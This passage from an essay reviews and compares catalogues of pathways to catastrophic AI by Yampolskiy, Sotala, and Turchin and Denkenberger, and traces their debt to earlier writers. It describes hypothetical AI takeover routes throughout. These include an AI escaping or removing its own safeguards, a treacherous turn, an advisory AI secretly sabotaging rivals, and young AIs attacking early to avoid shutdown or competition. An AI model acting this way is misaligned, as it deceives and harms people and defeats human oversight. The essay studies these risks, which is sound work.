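In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classifies dangerous machines by when and why they became dangerous. He distinguishes two stages, before and after deployment, and four causes, of which three are external and the fourth is the machine's own development.

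| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a robot soldier, or an insider sabotages the code | A hacker reverses the machine's goal |
| By mistake | The makers choose a goal that conflicts with human values | The machine mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | Somebody runs an AI found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray changes one bit of memory |
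| Independently | A self-improving machine starts to pursue goals of its own | A superhuman machine removes its own safeguards |

The hospital machine became dangerous by mistake before deployment, because its designers left out part of what they wanted. The same deaths could have had other causes. A saboteur could have left that part out deliberately. A cosmic ray could have switched off whatever kept the machine friendly, though Yampolskiy considers this very unlikely. A hacker could have reversed the goal so that the machine tried to make as many people sick as possible. In a similar example from Yampolskiy, changing one sign makes a system maximise cancer cases instead of curing them.

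Bostrom's scheme classified the disasters that could follow from one mistake by the designers, whereas Yampolskiy's grid classifies the different causes that could lead to the same disaster. Yampolskiy's grid is more useful to someone who has to protect a system, because different causes call for different safeguards, and carefully reviewing a system's goal before launch won't prevent someone from hacking it a year later.

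Yampolskiy's external causes closely match the three classes of the Oxford volume: hostile acts, unintended consequences and nature. His fourth cause, "independently", helps with a difficulty in that volume, where deliberate killing by a machine still counted as an accident because the machine's makers meant no harm. Yampolskiy can class the killing under this fourth cause if the machine developed the intention by changing itself.

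Yampolskiy's row for mistakes includes both the technical and the philosophical failures of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. It also includes the upload of an "unvetted human", whose greed and envy he expects greater power to amplify, although Bostrom's takeover by an upload had required no design error. Yampolskiy also lists under mistakes an AI that the Islamic State builds to enforce Sharia law and that works as intended. People in the West might call it malevolent, he writes, just as the Islamic State might object to a Western AI that enforced liberal democracy. Neither case involves a mistake, unless building something that other people will hate counts as one. He concedes that most of the problems he reports would fit more than one cell.

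Yampolskiy differs most from the early writers in what he considers urgent. He thinks the most important problem in AI safety is a machine that people deliberately make malevolent, a danger that Bostrom's 2002 article and the Oxford volume only mentioned. He argues that sceptics who doubt that harmful side effects will appear in finished systems can't raise the same doubt about harm that somebody designed. He adds that such a machine would be the most dangerous of all because its designer could include every other kind of unsafe feature. This supports a claim about how bad the machine could be but doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one. A designer who wanted a superintelligence to stay cruel would also have to solve the problem of keeping its goals stable.

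Yampolskiy believed that nobody had systematically classified the pathways to malevolent AI before. The claim is fair if read narrowly, because Yudkowsky had sorted AI failures in 2001 by which part was faulty, not by when the fault arose and where it came from. Among Yampolskiy's 46 references, the only early survey of dangers is Joy's essay, which he cites for a closing remark that the future may not need us. He cites none of the four early schemes but does cite other early work by the same writers, including Bostrom's 2006 article on the singleton and Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they had more time and intelligence.

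Some early ideas reached him indirectly. For example, he cites Turchin's 2015 failure map, which drew heavily on Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, for the danger that an AI will build "excessive infrastructure for trivial goals".

### Sotala's combinations

In the usual story about AI risk, one project builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) thinks this could happen but objects to relying on it, because a story with so many details gives critics many places to attack and people who concentrate on it may overlook other routes. Yudkowsky had given a similar warning in 2008 about his own story of an AI that orders custom molecules by courier.

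The work that he summarises there, Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, is a chapter in a 2018 book that Yampolskiy edited. "Disjunctive" means that any one of several events would be enough for a disaster. Sotala builds each scenario by answering five questions:

- How much power does the AI gain? A *decisive* strategic advantage is enough for complete world domination, and a *major* one is enough to cause a global catastrophe.
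- How capable does the AI have to be before it turns against people?
- Where do its capabilities come from? It may improve itself rapidly, advance together with other AIs, have a few especially dangerous skills, or receive power gradually.
- How does it become free to act? It may escape, people may release it, or it may remain confined while everyone follows its advice.
- Is there one AI or several?

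With all the subdivisions, Sotala lists nine sources of capability and nine ways to become free. Combined with two levels of power and a choice between one AI and several, these give 2 × 9 × 9 × 2, or 324, combinations, without counting the question of when the AI turns. These are not 324 separate dangers, because if an intelligence explosion is impossible, for instance, every combination that includes one is ruled out. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala had earlier described four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and pointed out that they don't exclude one another. For example, an AI that had gained power gradually might later find a way to become far more powerful.

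Sotala's main addition is the idea of *crucial capabilities*. An AI doesn't have to surpass humans at everything to be dangerous, because skill in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation might be enough. How much skill it needs depends on the world's defences. He points out that a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war.

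Suppose the hospital machine is mediocre at most things but better at virology than any biologist. The hospitals give it control of a laboratory because their competitors have done the same. It releases a virus to kill everyone so that no sick people remain, and 200 million die before doctors contain the outbreak. In Sotala's terms, a single AI with a low threshold for turning against people has gained a major advantage through biological warfare, after its owners released it for economic reasons. This disaster could not appear on Bostrom's 2002 lists because humanity recovers.

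Sotala also asks why an AI would attack before it was sure of winning, rather than wait as Bostrom's treacherous turn suggests. One reason may be that a rival could act first. In an invented example, an AI has a 10% chance of success if it attacks today and a 60% chance if it waits a year, but there is a 90% chance that a competitor will move first and ruin its plan. Waiting therefore gives it only a 6% chance of success, so it attacks today. In a scenario that Sotala calls "The wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems reason like this and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

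Two of his other scenarios involve no escape. In one, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI, which secretly sabotages other companies' AI projects until Google dominates the world. In the other, people hand over more and more functions to AIs because the results are good, and eventually depend on them too much to stop. Kaczynski described much the same dependence in the passage that Joy quoted in 2000. The resemblance alone doesn't show that Sotala took the idea from that passage, since anyone who has seen an organisation come to depend on its computers could think of it.

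Sotala takes the concepts of a decisive strategic advantage and the treacherous turn from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but argues that neither has to work as Bostrom supposed. He also cites Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume for its definition of a catastrophic risk as one that threatens serious harm worldwide. Like other readers of the volume, he sets the threshold at 10 million deaths. He needs this wider class because he is concerned with partial AI disasters as well as total ones.

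### Turchin and Denkenberger's levels and agents

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the harm. They expect AI to become more powerful over time, so a scenario's power level indicates how long people have to prepare for it, while its cause indicates whose behaviour has to change.

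They distinguish three main levels. *Narrow* AI does particular tasks and doesn't improve itself. *Young* AI is somewhat more capable than most humans, has begun to improve itself and still has to fight for survival. *Mature* AI controls at least the Earth. Ten columns cover causes across these levels, including human error, deliberate terror, owners who risk everyone's safety for profit, faults in the AI, conflicts among several agents, and the absence of an AI that could have prevented some other disaster.

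The hospital machine's place in this grid changes as it develops. If a company installs a narrow version without proper tests because it wants to beat its competitors, the danger comes from human risk-taking. If the machine takes over the world and carries out its misstated goal, it belongs in the column for wrongly aligned AI, with Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine. If it later breaks down while everyone's medical care depends on it, the cause is a fault in the AI. The first case calls for action by the company's managers, the second by the researchers who specify the goal, and the third by engineers who can build a backup.

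Turchin and Denkenberger give narrow AI far more attention than any of the early schemes do. They imagine a computer virus that can write convincing e-mails and adapt itself to cars, drones and home robots, and another that extorts money and pays people to improve it. They concede that a virus confined to one kind of target would probably not cause extinction. Extinction would take many viruses at once, or one that could affect nearly every computer, especially one designed to do as much damage as possible.

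A young AI is dangerous because it has to act quickly, since its owners might switch it off or other projects might overtake it. Turchin and Denkenberger guess that about 100 teams are trying to build general AI and will succeed at evenly spaced times within two years, or about one every 7.3 days (730/100). If the dates were random instead, there would be an even chance that the second team would succeed within five days of the first. A young AI might therefore start a nuclear war or release a simple biological weapon to stop its competitors.

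The number of teams and the two-year period are both guesses. Even if they are right, a week is short only if self-improvement is slow. In a hard takeoff lasting hours, the second team would be far too late. Turchin and Denkenberger think a week may not be enough because an AI has to test each new version of itself.

They cite the early texts much more than Yampolskiy does. They take the expected course of AI development from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and *Superintelligence*, which they call "canonical". They also credit the smile-seeking machine to the 2008 chapter and the seed AI to the 2001 document. Hanson's chapter in the Oxford volume supports their claim that damage to infrastructure could bring down civilisation, and Joy's essay supports a passage on the slow erosion of human values.

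They cite Bostrom's 2002 article three times, first to set aside most of its subject, because they count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe. They also cite it for the danger of a permanent global dictatorship, which is hard to fit into that narrower definition. The third citation is for the word "shriek", which they apply to an AI that leaves for space and prevents humans from following or building another AI, though people would go on living much as they do now.

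This would be a crunch by Bostrom's main definition, and it is a shriek only under his note about a superintelligence that holds humanity back. Turchin and Denkenberger don't mention that note. They keep the term "shriek" without the distinctions Bostrom used to define it, and explain it simply as a reduction of human potential.

They don't always cite the early texts for their examples either. They credit the paperclip machine to a comment Yudkowsky posted in 2017, although Bostrom had published the example in 2003. For Lenat's program Eurisko, they cite a 1984 article by Lenat and John Seely Brown and a paper by Yampolskiy instead of the 2001 document. They write that a self-copying rule "killed" Eurisko, although in the account Yudkowsky quoted, Lenat found a way to protect the program.

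### A shared framework or shared material

The table shows where each catalogue's material came from. Sotala's row covers his summary and the definition he takes from Bostrom and Cirkovic. The summary has no reference list, so the chapter may cite early texts that are missing from the row.

| Catalogue | Early texts cited | Shared terms | Shared examples | Sorting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Joy (2000), in passing | Singleton, wireheading, treacherous turn | Few | Time and cause; resembles the Oxford volume's three classes |
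| Sotala | Oxford volume (2008), for a definition | Catastrophic risk, treacherous turn | The AI that escapes and takes over | Five questions about power; no early model |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Bostrom (2002), Yudkowsky (2001, 2008), Hanson (2008), Joy (2000) | Seed AI, shriek, singleton | Smile-seeking machine, Eurisko | Level and cause; follows later work |

The evidence that the early schemes supplied the framework is inconclusive. The best evidence is that Yampolskiy's external causes match the Oxford volume's classes. He might have learned of those classes from Seth Baum, who reviewed the volume in 2009 and commented on a draft of Yampolskiy's paper. But Yampolskiy doesn't cite the volume, and people sorted misfortunes into malice, accident and nature long before 2008. The volume also has no counterpart to his division between the periods before and after deployment.

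Turchin and Denkenberger name the sources of their structure, and none is an early scheme. They describe Yampolskiy's grid as similar to theirs but with "lower resolution". They take the contrast between "error" and "terror" from Phil Torres. They themselves add the gambling owners and the conflicts among several agents.

All three catalogues sort mainly by the path to disaster. None uses bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers as headings, and none divides its failures into technical and philosophical ones. Two of them also give a large place to AI below human level, which none of the early schemes did. The later writers therefore probably took examples and vocabulary from the early ones but devised most of the structure themselves. The main exception is the account of how AI develops. Turchin and Denkenberger's grid is new, but they rely on Yudkowsky's account when they arrange their scenarios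 around one AI that improves itself, escapes and becomes a singleton.

In a 2017 paper outside the three catalogues, Anthony Barrett and Baum used fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it, to model how a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe. Their reference list includes Yudkowsky's 2001 document and 2008 chapter, as well as Bostrom's 2013 article and *Superintelligence*, but not Bostrom's 2002 article. So not everyone in this small field neglected Yudkowsky's early texts as Yampolskiy did, but Bostrom's newer work had begun to replace his old lists.

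*Superintelligence* (2014) makes the influence of the early schemes hard to measure. Yudkowsky's Nightmare Scenario of 2001 already describes an AI that pretends to be friendly until it can win, but the later catalogues all use Bostrom's name for the idea, the "treacherous turn". A writer who learned it from Bostrom's book would owe something to the 2001 document without having read it.

Turchin had translated Bostrom's 2002 article into Russian, so his use of "shriek" shows only that one early participant remembered the word, not that it had spread. He and Denkenberger cite neither his 2008 monograph nor his 2015 map, yet they describe the course of AI failures in almost the same stages as the map. Counting citations therefore understates what Turchin carried over from his own work.

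The catalogues' authors also knew one another. Yampolskiy thanks Turchin, Baum and Barrett for comments, and Turchin and Denkenberger thank Yampolskiy and Baum. The publication list in Sotala's *Academic Papers* includes a 2015 survey written with Yampolskiy and a 2010 talk on "Pathways to dangerous artificial intelligences", a phrase very close to Yampolskiy's later title. It also includes a 2019 paper whose fourteen authors include Sotala, Turchin, Yampolskiy, Baum, Hanson, Sandberg and Torres. Agreement among the three catalogues is therefore not independent evidence of what the early texts contributed.

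*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, in turn uses Yampolskiy's grid as the starting point for a classification by cause. Using a language model to produce fake news for political gain, for example, falls under deliberate causes after deployment. The project says it chose the grid because it is simple, comprehensive and clearly defined, and because Yampolskiy's paper was the fifth most cited of those it had found, with 116 citations. Bostrom's categories don't sort by cause, so they could hardly have served as the starting point.

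The vocabulary of the early schemes has lasted better than their categories. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a history of the field, treats AI as a possible source of "global catastrophic risks", the term in the title of the 2008 volume. It defines AI existential safety as preventing risks whose moral significance is comparable to or greater than that of human extinction. Like Bostrom's 2002 definition, this can include disasters that people survive, but it doesn't require treating posthumanity as the goal.
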